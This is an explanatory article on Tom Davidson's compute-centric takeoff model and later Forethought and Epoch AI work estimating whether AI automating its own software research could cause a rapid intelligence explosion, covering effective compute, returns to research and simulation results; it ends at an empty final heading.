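# Effective compute in Tom Davidson's takeoff model and the software intelligence explosion

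## What is effective compute, and how did Davidson's 2023 model forecast with it?

Effective compute measures the resources behind an AI system by multiplying the computing used to train the system by the quality of the algorithms that use it. A better algorithm therefore counts as more computing, which puts progress from larger data centres and progress from better ideas on one scale. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. Training runs take so many FLOPs that people in the field count them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten.

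In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson (2023) used this scale to estimate how many years would pass between the time when AI could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks and the time when it could readily perform them all. He calls this period the takeoff. The foundation then called Open Philanthropy published the report.

The long version, *Takeoff speeds report*, defines the terms of the question. Tasks are weighted by what people earned doing them in 2020. AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations could profitably adapt their work to use AI for it within a year of making that a priority. Automating the task also requires enough computing to run all the copies of the AI that the work needs. If people worldwide write a billion emails a day, AI could automate email only once it could write more than a billion a day of similar quality.

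Davidson admits that the choice of 20% is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as driverless cars might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. World GDP was about $100 trillion, roughly half of it labour income, so AI that did a fifth of that labour would add about $10 trillion a year.

### Three factors and one large assumption

For the largest training run at any moment, the definition expands into three factors:

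effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

"Software" is the amount of effective compute that each physical FLOP yields. If it doubles, the same chips do twice as much. One FLOP with the algorithms of 2025, in Davidson's illustration, might be worth ten with those of 2020. Because the three factors multiply, their logarithms add, and so do their growth rates:

g(effective compute) = g(software) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(dollars)

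If software grows at 30% a year and the other two at 20% each (as continuous rates), effective compute grows at 70%.

Effective compute depends on the strong assumption that some amount of computing, perhaps an absurdly large one, would have been enough to build AGI with the ideas of 2020, if experts had had a few years to experiment with it. AGI here means AI that can perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Davidson's median estimate of that amount is 10³⁶ FLOP, at a time when the largest training run had used about 3 × 10²⁴. Under this assumption, new algorithms only reduce the amount of computing needed. Effective compute could not measure an invention that did something no quantity of computing could do with 2020 ideas.

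The assumption comes from Bio Anchors, a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra. She used the human brain and its evolution as yardsticks to estimate how much computing it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, then worked out when a training run would reach that size. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected at the time that a new paradigm would make the calculation irrelevant. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, finds that no such paradigm had appeared by early 2026. It attributes the gains since 2020 to scaling up and to improvements that researchers can express as a multiple of compute. This is decent support for the effective compute scale so far, but it can't settle whether the last and hardest tasks also lie on it.

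Davidson describes two major changes to Cotra's method in a post on the draft, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. In his model, hardware and software progress depends on research spending instead of following a fixed exponential rate. AI also begins to automate work, including AI research, well before it can do everything.

### The effective FLOP gap

Davidson describes takeoff in terms of a distance and a speed. The distance is the effective FLOP gap, which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks. His best guess is 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), a factor of 10,000, and he considers anything from about 1 to 8 OOMs plausible.

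Davidson acknowledges that the evidence for the size of the gap is thin. He gets the upper bound by subtraction. If AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP to train, and an AI trained with 10²⁷ FLOP would still be unable to do 20% of tasks (which he thought likely), then the gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AGI is less than 9 orders of magnitude.

Experience with language models suggests a gap of about 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs). OpenAI's GPT-3 used roughly 300 times the training compute of GPT-2, and anyone could try both and compare them. Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might span the gap, and 300 × 300 is 90,000. Comparing brain sizes suggests a smaller gap. Among humans, a 10% larger brain goes with about 5 extra IQ points. If that held up to a brain ten times larger, the gain would be about 120 points, which looks like enough to cover the whole range. A model ten times larger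 might need 100 times the training compute, so the gap would be 2 OOMs. Davidson calls this extrapolation heroic. It also ignores how uneven AI's abilities are. A system far below human level overall can be good enough at some jobs to automate them early, which widens the gap.

Partly automating a job is often awkward, so AI may do little in practice until it can do nearly the whole job, which would put the thresholds for 20% and full automation close together. But full automation may require training on tasks that last a month, while 20% automation needs only ten-second tasks, and that difference alone comes to more than 5 OOMs. The estimate of 4 OOMs is a compromise between conflicting arguments, so every result that depends on it is imprecise too.

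### A forecast without automation

To estimate the speed, Davidson first assumes that people invest heavily in AI but the AI itself never helps. He uses a semi-endogenous growth model, an economic model in which research effort produces progress and each further step takes more effort. Fitted to historical data, it gives about 1.25 doublings of software for each doubling of cumulative software research spending, and about 5 doublings of FLOP per dollar for each doubling of cumulative hardware research spending. The 1.25 figure is an early and shaky estimate of the central number in the later debate over a software intelligence explosion.

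He then assumes that investors at some point "wake up" to what AI could earn. From then on:

- Cumulative software spending grows at about 25% a year, so software grows at 1.25 × 25%, or 31%, and doubles every 2.2 years.
- Annual hardware research spending grows at 17%. The cumulative total responds slowly, since it includes all the spending of earlier decades, so FLOP per dollar doubles only every three years at first.
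- World spending on AI computing doubles every three years.

In OOMs a year, that is 0.14 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.34, and somewhat more as hardware research speeds up. Davidson uses about 0.4. Growth is faster for a while, at about 0.7 OOMs a year in total, because the largest training run used only a small share of the world's chips, and a developer could enlarge it simply by taking a bigger share.

Suppose the bigger share supplies one of the four OOMs. The other factors must then supply the remaining three, which takes about 8 years at 0.4 OOMs a year. If the gap were 2 OOMs, they would have to supply only one, which would take two or three years. Halving the gap cuts the time by well over half, which is one reason the size of the gap matters so much.

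### One step of the Full Takeoff Model

The full simulation, which Davidson calls the Full Takeoff Model, adds the feedback from automation. Each time step begins by multiplying the three factors to get the effective compute of the largest training run. This determines which tasks AI can perform. At the best-guess settings, 10³² effective FLOP is enough for 20% of tasks and 10³⁶ is enough for all of them. The model also checks that there is enough computing to run the AIs, and there usually is.

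AI then takes over its share of the tasks in software research, hardware research and the wider economy. Better software and cheaper chips raise effective compute directly. Higher GDP raises it by increasing training budgets, because companies spend a fraction of GDP on training. The next step starts from these new values, and AI can do a little more. The wake-up comes when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. Human and machine contributions multiply, so if extra people and money double the input to hardware research and automation doubles it again, the input is four times as large.

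How much does automating a share x of the tasks help? Imagine output Y as a combination of many equally important tasks:

Y = (average of yᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here yᵢ is the amount of work done on task i, and ρ determines how easily extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another, which is hard when ρ is negative. When AI takes over a share x of the tasks, people move to the remaining ones, and each of those gets 1/(1−x) times as much human labour. If AI only increases the work done on its own tasks by the same factor, output also rises by that factor, which is the minimum gain.

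The maximum gain comes when AI labour grows without limit. A huge number raised to a negative power is close to zero, so the automated tasks drop out of the average, and output rises by a factor of (1−x)^(1/ρ) × 1/(1−x). Davidson guesses that ρ is −0.5, which makes this factor 1/(1−x)³. Automating half the tasks therefore multiplies output by between 2 and 8. For 20% of tasks the range is 1.25 to about 2, and for 75% it is 4 to 64. Most of the acceleration comes late, when few tasks remain for people to do.

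The formula's output would grow without limit as x approaches 1. To prevent this, Davidson reserves some tasks for physical capital, which neither people nor AI can replace. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no additional machinery would raise GDP about sixfold and hardware progress about a hundredfold. In software research, the compute needed for experiments takes the place of machinery.

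### The 2023 results

| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple forecast, no automation | 8 |
| Full Takeoff Model, no automation | 12 |
| Full Takeoff Model, best-guess inputs | 5 |
| Monte Carlo median | 2.9 |
| Monte Carlo median, AGI at about 10³¹ FLOP | 1.7 |

Without help from AI, crossing the effective compute gap takes longer in the Full Takeoff Model than in the simple forecast, because the model includes more bottlenecks. Automation then makes the crossing about two and a half times as fast. In a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 runs with randomly drawn inputs, the median crossing time is shorter than in the best-guess run because the median gap is only 3.3 OOMs and, in many draws, AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy. The 10th percentile is 0.8 years and the 90th is 12.5 years. Full automation arrives in 2043 in the median run, ten years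 before the Bio Anchors median for AGI.

Davidson adjusted these numbers to reach his own view. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff in under a year, mostly to account for a possible sudden jump in capabilities, which a smooth model can't represent. He also lengthened takeoff in general by about 30% to account for delays in deploying AI and for tasks such as gathering data. His final estimate had a median of 3 years and a range (10th to 90th percentile) of 0.3 to 20 years. He expected going from AGI to far superhuman AI to take less than a year, mainly because of fast software progress.

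All these figures concern what AI could do, and deployment might lag well behind. The model has no delay between developing an AI and using it. It also leaves out data as an input. Scarce data could make takeoff slower, and plentiful data could make it faster. Davidson chose the growth rates for investment by hand instead of modeling how investors weigh costs and returns.

### Objections to the structure

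*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, argues that the parameters Davidson added for automation are as uncertain as the rest and dominate the output. His sensitivity analysis only partly supports this. The training requirement for AGI, which he took from Bio Anchors, matters most for takeoff speed, followed by the effective FLOP gap. The strength of bottlenecks from unautomated research tasks ranks lower.

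The curve that links effective compute to automation has a more specific problem. The code takes two numbers, the requirement for AGI and the gap, and derives every other level of automation from them by fixed proportions. Suppose someone decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than Davidson thought, and changes nothing else. AGI moves from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP while 20% automation stays at 10³², so the gap is now 7 OOMs. In the code, however, the requirement for 5% automation also falls by a factor of about twelve, and the investment boom starts more than two years sooner, even though a higher requirement for the hardest tasks is no reason for either change.

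One defence is that if tasks are spread widely above the 20% mark, they are probably spread widely below it too. This is a reasonable default but not evidence, and it affects one of the report's main findings. Davidson argues that, for a fixed AGI requirement, a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner, because weaker systems arrive earlier and speed up the research. The model produces this result when one widens the gap and holds everything else fixed. But whatever makes takeoff slow in practice, such as difficulty fitting AI into real work, could easily also reduce how much early AI helps research, and then AGI might come later.

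### What later data did to the inputs

The model's inputs have had a harder test than its structure. Alexander draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the forecasts with data from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson expected the effective compute of training runs to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and the price of computing, which is impressive given how much the industry has built since. Their main error was on software, which they expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by about 200%.

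Davidson had assumed that software doubled every 2.5 years, whereas a threefold gain each year means a doubling in under eight months. He knew that most measurements in particular domains showed doubling times of one to two years, but he followed Cotra in choosing a slower figure to be cautious. She had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, and had then lowered the rate. Alexander attributes the error to the fact that matching an old system is an easy task with little left to gain, while progress at the frontier is much faster.

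Growth of 10.7-fold a year is just over one OOM, so takeoff across a 4-OOM gap would take about four years with no speed-up from automation, compared with eight in the simple 2023 forecast. Davidson's 2025 work uses about 10-fold a year, which also gives about four years.

Four years is still a rough figure. Part of the growth in effective compute comes from rising budgets, which can't keep multiplying at this rate for long. The new data help estimate how fast effective compute is growing, but the size of the gap is still a guess. Davidson concedes that no one can straightforwardly measure the share of tasks AI can perform. If software was improving faster than he thought, the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was probably also larger in effective compute than the 300-fold increase in physical compute, and an estimate of the gap based on that step should be a little larger.

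The forecast date has moved more than the takeoff time. With Crox's corrections, the model gives full automation around 2030. Faster growth alone brings the date to about 2034. The rest of the change comes from a much lower training requirement for AGI, about 2 × 10³² FLOP, which rests on a guess that the systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also puts the updated model's median in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The original forecast of 2043 is therefore outdated by the model's own logic. The forecast that takeoff will last a few years has held up better, partly because it can't be tested yet.

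### GATE

Epoch AI, which had also programmed the Full Takeoff Model, published a successor, *GATE*, in 2025. Davidson set the growth of spending by hand. GATE's main change is to have an idealised planner divide the economy's output between consumption and investment, including investment in AI, to maximise the value of consumption over time. The planner invests earlier if it expects a large return from automation. Rapid expansion costs extra, as when an industry rushes to build chip factories. Users can also add uncertainty about how much compute automation requires, or have the planner undervalue research whose benefits go to others.

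GATE's planner replaces one of the weakest parts of Davidson's model with a more principled approach, although a planner who serves the whole economy poorly represents competing companies. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE's median settings give AGI in 2034.

GATE keeps the same effective compute scale. It still combines all algorithmic progress into one number and leaves out data, which its documentation lists as limitations, and both may be serious. Epoch AI has since argued that much of the progress credited to better algorithms may come from better data, and that a large part of the measured gains may come from a few changes that help mainly in very large training runs. An improvement that multiplies effective compute by two in a small run and by twenty in a large one has no single value to put into the formula. If much of the progress depends on the size of the run in this way,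 some of the "software" growth of recent years depended on the growth in chips.

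## When does AI that improves its own software speed up progress?

Software, chips and spending all grow in Davidson's 2023 model, but software can respond to automation much faster than chip factories can. He and Daniel Eth looked at software alone in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson now works.

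Eth and Davidson assume that AI can do all the work of the human researchers at an AI company, while the company's stock of chips stays fixed. Better software then lets the same chips do more research, which produces better software. But researchers find the easy ideas first, so each improvement takes more work than the last. If the feedback outweighs this growing difficulty, progress keeps accelerating, which they call a software intelligence explosion. Otherwise, progress gets an initial boost from automation and then slows down.

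### A toy model

Suppose a company's AIs write one research paper a month. It takes two papers to double their efficiency the first time, and each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. After two months, the same chips can run twice as many AIs, which write two papers a month. The second doubling needs 6 papers and takes 3 months. The third needs 18 papers, at four a month, and takes 4.5 months. Progress slows because the number of papers needed triples with each doubling, while the number of AIs only doubles.

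If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first three need 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, and take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months. Each doubling takes a quarter less time than the one before, so even an infinite series would take only 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months. In reality, software would reach some limit first.

Because the workforce doubles at each step, progress speeds up if doubling software takes less than a doubling of cumulative research effort, and slows down if it takes more. Eth and Davidson use r for the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the fizzling case, the total number of papers ever written has to roughly triple for each doubling of software. Tripling is about 1.6 doublings, so r is about 1/1.6, or 0.63. In the accelerating case, r is about 1.7. When r is exactly 1, software keeps doubling at a steady rate.

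Using a single number assumes that each doubling of effort produces the same number of doublings of software. Many technologies follow a similar pattern. For example, the costs of transistors and solar panels have fallen by a steady proportion each time cumulative production doubled. This evidence is indirect, and Forethought concedes that an error in the assumption could overturn the whole analysis.

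### The general derivation

Davidson and Tom Houlden derive the same threshold from a semi-endogenous growth model in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Leaving out some constants, the model has three equations:

S′ = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)

R = L^α · C^(1−α)

L = d · S

S is the level of software and S′ is how fast it is rising. R is research input, which combines cognitive labour L with the compute C that researchers use for experiments. The constants a and d only set the scale. The exponents matter more:

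- λ measures how much it helps to do more research at the same time. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. At 0.6, doubling research input makes progress about 1.5 times as fast.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.
- α measures how much labour matters compared with experiments. At 0.5, they matter equally.

The third equation closes the loop. AI now does all the labour, so software that is twice as good supplies twice as much labour from the same chips. Substituting it into the other two, holding C fixed and dividing by S gives the growth rate of software:

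S′/S = constant × S^(λα − β)

The growth rate of software rises as software improves only if λα is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λα/β is greater than 1. Each time software doubles, the next doubling takes 2^(β − λα) times as long.

Davidson and Houlden's median values are 0.5 for α, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, so r is (0.5 × 0.6)/0.25, or 1.2. At these values, each doubling of software takes only about 3% less time than the last. If r stayed constant, software would have to double 20 times, a millionfold improvement, before progress was twice as fast. Whether progress accelerates depends on r, but how sharply it accelerates also depends on the size of the exponents.

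When r is above 1, the equation predicts that software reaches infinity at a finite date, as in the toy model. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this result depends on the form of the equation. If S′ were proportional to S × log S, software would grow faster than any exponential but never reach infinity. He also points out that a model in which software only makes AI cheaper to run describes a "labour explosion", in which researchers become more numerous but no smarter. He considers this something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

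### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the past growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort. For algorithms in general, the median efficiency gain on large problems was 28% a year. Measures of the research workforce, such as US programming jobs and computer science degrees, grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4. Forethought warns readers to be especially sceptical of this figure and gives more specific estimates for several fields. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) also lists newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), who measured research effort by publications in each field.

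| Field | r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision (earlier estimate) | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | – |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – |
| Solvers for logic problems (SAT) | 3.5 | – |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes values below 1. All the AI estimates come from a time when compute was also growing, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from having more chips. Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software as a whole is 1 to 4, which falls to about 0.5 to 2 when they allow for fixed hardware.

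### A new unit, and five adjustments

In 2023, Davidson counted software as having doubled when half as much training compute gave the same result. In 2025, Davidson and Houlden count a doubling as any gain that speeds up AI research as much as running twice as many AI copies in parallel. They need this unit because their model treats software as a supply of labour. They estimate that doubling training efficiency equals about two doublings in the new unit, since a developer can use it to train a more capable model. The new median of 1.2 is therefore only about 0.6 in the old unit, compared with Davidson's 2023 estimate of 1.25.

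Forethought starts from the earlier vision estimate of 1.4, which it considers the best data, and adjusts it five times:

- From 1.4 to 2.8, for better capabilities. Small machine learning experiments suggest that doubling training efficiency is worth 1.7 doublings of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden use 2.
- From 2.8 to 4, for improvements after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, prompting and the software tools around a model.
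- From 4 to 3, because compute for experiments would stop growing.
- From 3 to 1.7, because the scale of hardware would stop growing. In the past, each new scale gave researchers fresh, easy ideas to find. OpenAI's study of image classifiers, which Cotra also used, held performance fixed and found a doubling every 16 months, while Epoch AI's method gave 9 months, so they multiply by 9/16.
- From 1.7 to 1.2, because returns will have worsened by the time AI can do all the research. This assumes that software is about 10 OOMs from its limits, that r falls in a straight line to zero over that distance, and that progress covers three of those OOMs by 2030.

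Only the 9/16 comes directly from measured rates, both for image classifiers but over different periods. Some indirect evidence supports the doubling for capabilities. The adjustments for post-training and experiments are judgements, and the last adjustment depends on a guess about how far software can improve. If full automation came before 2030, software would have covered less of that distance and r would be higher.

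Small changes to these steps can move r across the threshold of 1. If the 2 is replaced with 1.7, the figure from the machine learning experiments, and everything else stays the same, r is about 1.0. With 2.5, r is 1.5. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with about a 60% probability that it is above 1.

The reduction in r to account for experiments may also be too small. If experiment compute had grown as fast as the research workforce, then with α at 0.5, half the past progress would be due to compute, and r would fall from 4 to 2. Davidson and Houlden lower r only to 3 because they think the most important experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply of compute, so companies can't run many more of them than before.

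As a check, they also estimate r from runtime efficiency alone, which avoids converting capability gains into extra copies. A fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts the compute needed to run a model by a factor of two to four, so they lower 1.4 to about 1. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques that reduce the compute needed to run a finished model, such as storing its numbers less precisely. But this check leaves out the last three adjustments in the main chain, which together cut r by about 70%. If those adjustments applied in full here, r would be 0.3 to 0.6. The case for an r above 1 therefore depends heavily on how many extra copies a gain in capability is equivalent to.

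### Can many weak researchers replace a strong one?

In the standard model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli, an economist at the research centre GovAI, finds this implausible. The model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Converting capability gains into extra copies doesn't avoid this problem, because the conversion also assumes that enough extra copies can substitute for greater capability.

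Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on those tasks. More work on one task only partly makes up for a shortage on another. Progress then keeps accelerating only if two ratios are both above 1:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

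capability returns = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is lower when tasks are harder to substitute for each other. He uses 0.61.

If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks quickly, but research then has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks. In the long run, the lower ratio determines whether progress accelerates.

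Tadepalli divides the growth rate of AI efficiency, 0.92 a year, by that of staff at leading AI companies, 0.86 a year (both as continuous rates). The result is 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. On the central estimate, efficiency is growing only slightly faster than staff.

He measures AI capability using time horizons from METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. Based on the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only humans could do before.

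Capability returns are estimated at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. They are high partly because, as in Davidson's 2023 model, the last tasks that only humans can do limit how much all the others contribute. Each doubling of research effort cuts the share of these human-only tasks by a factor of about 2.5, which raises the ceiling on research about elevenfold. AI must be efficient enough to make use of that higher ceiling.

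The capability and efficiency ratios are both above 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's Monte Carlo draws. Only the capability ratio is above 1 in 37% of draws, only the efficiency ratio in 7%, and neither in 7%. He says the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input distributions to span the published evidence, which is noisy and comes from the past. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, since its ratio is the lower of the two in 80% of draws.

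Uncertainty about efficiency also affects the result most. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress lead to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Three of the four estimates behind the 0.92 are between 0.92 and 1.17 a year. The fourth, which counts only gains that don't depend on the scale of training, is 0.09.

The result also depends on which researchers are counted. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by only about 23% a year. Dividing by that rate instead would raise the estimate of efficiency returns above 4. Staff at the leading companies are probably closer to the relevant work, but those companies also build on ideas from outside.

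The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, so progress could stall even if both conditions held. It also counts AI that outperforms the best human researchers at a task only as a gain in efficiency, so it could not easily represent an explosion that came from superhuman judgement about which ideas to pursue.

### How fast would progress accelerate?

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Eth and Davidson, work out what Ho and Whitfill's estimates would imply. If r stayed at 1.2 to 1.9 after full automation and no other bottlenecks emerged, progress would become ten times faster than it is today within about a year and a half.

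The calculation uses the average values of λ (1.40) and β (1.01) across three fields. With these values, each doubling of software takes 76% as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the current doubling time, and nine doublings take about 17 months in total. By then the pace of software progress has increased slightly more than tenfold.

The λ of 1.40 is hard to believe because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, when duplicated work should make the gain less than twofold. With the same r but Davidson and Houlden's λ of 0.6, a tenfold acceleration would take about three years. However, the calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out the immediate jump in speed that a huge new AI workforce might bring.

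It also leaves out the need for compute to run experiments, which amounts to setting α to 1. With α at 0.5, Ho and Whitfill's figures would fall from 1.89 to 0.95 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.63 for vision.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the data could bias the results in either direction. Growing compute probably inflated past returns. But most estimates leave out gains from post-training and better tools. Also, if a genius is worth more than any number of mediocre researchers, capability gains could add more research labour than the model assumes.

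Counting authors in one field misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas it borrowed, which biases r up or down depending on how fast those fields grew. The estimates also measure training efficiency, while the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on how much compute each copy needs to run. Economists have tested models of this kind on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion.

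## How fast and how far would a software intelligence explosion go?

How dramatic a software intelligence explosion would be depends on r, how fast progress is at the start, and how much room software has left to improve. Davidson and Houlden's 2025 paper for Forethought simulates one that begins when an AI company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much cognitive labour. From then on, the company's compute stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work to check whether it is safe or legal.

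Each run draws four inputs at random:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

For every input except the distance, each doubling within the range is equally likely, so a speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32. The last input, p, is λα from the growth model. If p is 0.3, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.2 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence on the value of λ, the part of p that reflects duplicated work.

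### The initial speed-up

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) interviewed five current or former researchers at leading AI companies and asked them to imagine this 900-fold increase in labour. They estimated that AI progress as a whole would be 2 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden double this mean to 10 for software, because they assume software accounts for half of recent progress. The researchers also estimated the gains from separate sources, such as experiments without bugs. Multiplied together, these gains come to 14, or 28 for software.

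The five disagreed widely. One thought that allocating people and chips better would speed up a project by 5%, while another thought the speed-up would be a factor of 10 to 100. They also disagreed about whether progress would keep accelerating. One expected three years of progress to take about four months but ten years of progress to take three or four years, so a tenfold speed-up would shrink to about threefold. Another expected three years of progress to take one year and ten years of progress to take one or two, so the speed-up would grow.

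Forethought found the interviewees through its own contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. They also imagined that compute would keep growing, so their answers may be too high for a fixed stock of chips. Surveys like this are weak evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by the AI company Anthropic, it gave little weight to a staff survey about the use of AI models, partly because the sample was small and partly because METR's earlier research had shown that calibrated answers to similar questions are hard to get.

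Davidson and Houlden also use an estimate of 21 from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025). It supplements *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. An AI that thinks 30 times as fast has a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of thought. To estimate how much this would slow it down, Kokotajlo and Lifland started from an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that they would work 60% as fast with a tenth of their compute. They lowered this to 40% for researchers at the leading companies, whose work depends more on compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. Thirty times 22% is about 7, which they multiplied by 3 to account for having 30 times as many workers, giving 21. They arrived at the 3 by brainstorming.

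Kokotajlo and Lifland also use a method in which they list specific gains from AIs that match the best human researchers. These gains multiply to 417, which they consider too high, so they use 25.

The growth model itself implies that progress would be about 15 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 30^0.3, or 2.8, times as fast. Making each of them think 30 times as fast multiplies the pace by another 30^0.5, or 5.5. The second factor is larger because faster thinking doesn't cause the duplicated work that adding researchers does.

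Davidson and Houlden choose a median of 8, lower than most of these figures, because weaker AI will have found many of the easy improvements before full automation. All the estimates are guesses or depend on guessed exponents, so it is only mildly reassuring that several fall between 10 and 30.

### From one doubling to the next

The simulation moves forward one doubling of software at a time, using the growth model's rule rewritten in terms of p and r:

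next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

After each doubling, r falls by a fixed amount, chosen so that it reaches zero when software reaches its limits.

Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every 3 months. They start from Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubles every 8 or 9 months, shorten that to 6 months to include post-training improvements, and halve the result to convert to their unit, extra AI copies.

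With a speed-up of 8, the first doubling takes 11.4 days. At the median values, each doubling is about 3% shorter than the last, so the next two take 11.0 and 10.6 days, ignoring the decline in r. But r falls from 1.2 to 1 after only a sixth of the distance to the limits, and progress then slows.

If r starts at its high extreme of 3.6 and the other inputs stay at their medians, each early doubling of software takes about 14% less time than the one before, and software gets most of the way to its limits in about three months. If r starts at its low extreme of 0.4, each doubling takes at least 37% longer than the one before, and software doubles only about eight times in the first year.

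Eight doublings equal two years of software progress at the recent rate but only one year of total AI progress, because half of recent progress came from growing compute. With the stock of chips fixed, software has to supply all the progress, so three years of total progress takes six years' worth of software progress. An explosion with an r of 0.4 would therefore give about one year of total progress in its first year, which is no faster than today.

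### Results

The first row of this table gives the simulation's results. The second row is a calculation that is not from the paper. It assumes that the initial speed-up in software progress stays constant and that software never reaches a limit.

| | 3+ years of progress in one year | 10+ years in one year | 3+ years in four months | 10+ years in four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 57% | 18% | 41% | 12% |
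| Constant pace | 60% | 17% | 21% | 0% |

At a constant pace, making three years of progress in one year requires a speed-up of 6, and making ten years of progress requires a speed-up of 20. Under the assumed range, the initial speed-up has a 60% chance of exceeding 6 and a 17% chance of exceeding 20. The one-year results are close to these figures because runs that accelerate and runs that slow down roughly cancel out. If the range were half as high, from 1 to 16, the chance of exceeding 6 would fall from 60% to 35%.

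Acceleration matters much more over four months. It roughly doubles the chance of three years of progress, and ten years would be impossible without it because that would take a 60-fold speed-up. Whether r is above 1 therefore matters most for the extreme outcomes. The initial speed-up matters more for whether AI could make three years of progress in one year, and the main evidence on its size is a handful of small surveys.

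Three years of progress is a large advance, about the gap between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT, or between that version and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Davidson and Houlden also cite an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt of what might follow from six years of progress, a millionfold increase in effective compute. A company with 30,000 AI researchers thinking at 30 times human speed would end up with 30 million considerably more capable ones, thinking at 120 times human speed.

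Davidson and Houlden also test two changes to the simulation. The first allows for the time it takes to train each new generation of AI. Whenever the pace of software progress doubles, training has to take half as long, and one doubling of software goes towards shortening it. If the pace would otherwise have doubled after five doublings of software, it now takes six. Progress also slows down more gradually, because slower progress leaves more time for training. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one hardly changes.

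In the second change, AI speeds up research gradually before full automation. The chance of three years of progress in one year is then 59%, but the chance of ten years of progress rises to 32%, nearly double the original figure. Davidson attributes the increase mostly to different inputs. The main simulation uses a lower r and a shorter distance to the limits to account for improvements researchers will make before full automation. This version simulates those improvements directly, so it drops the adjustments. If the inputs were unchanged, a gradual start would make the explosion slower. Davidson and Houlden say their broad conclusion still holds despite the increase.

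### How far away are the limits?

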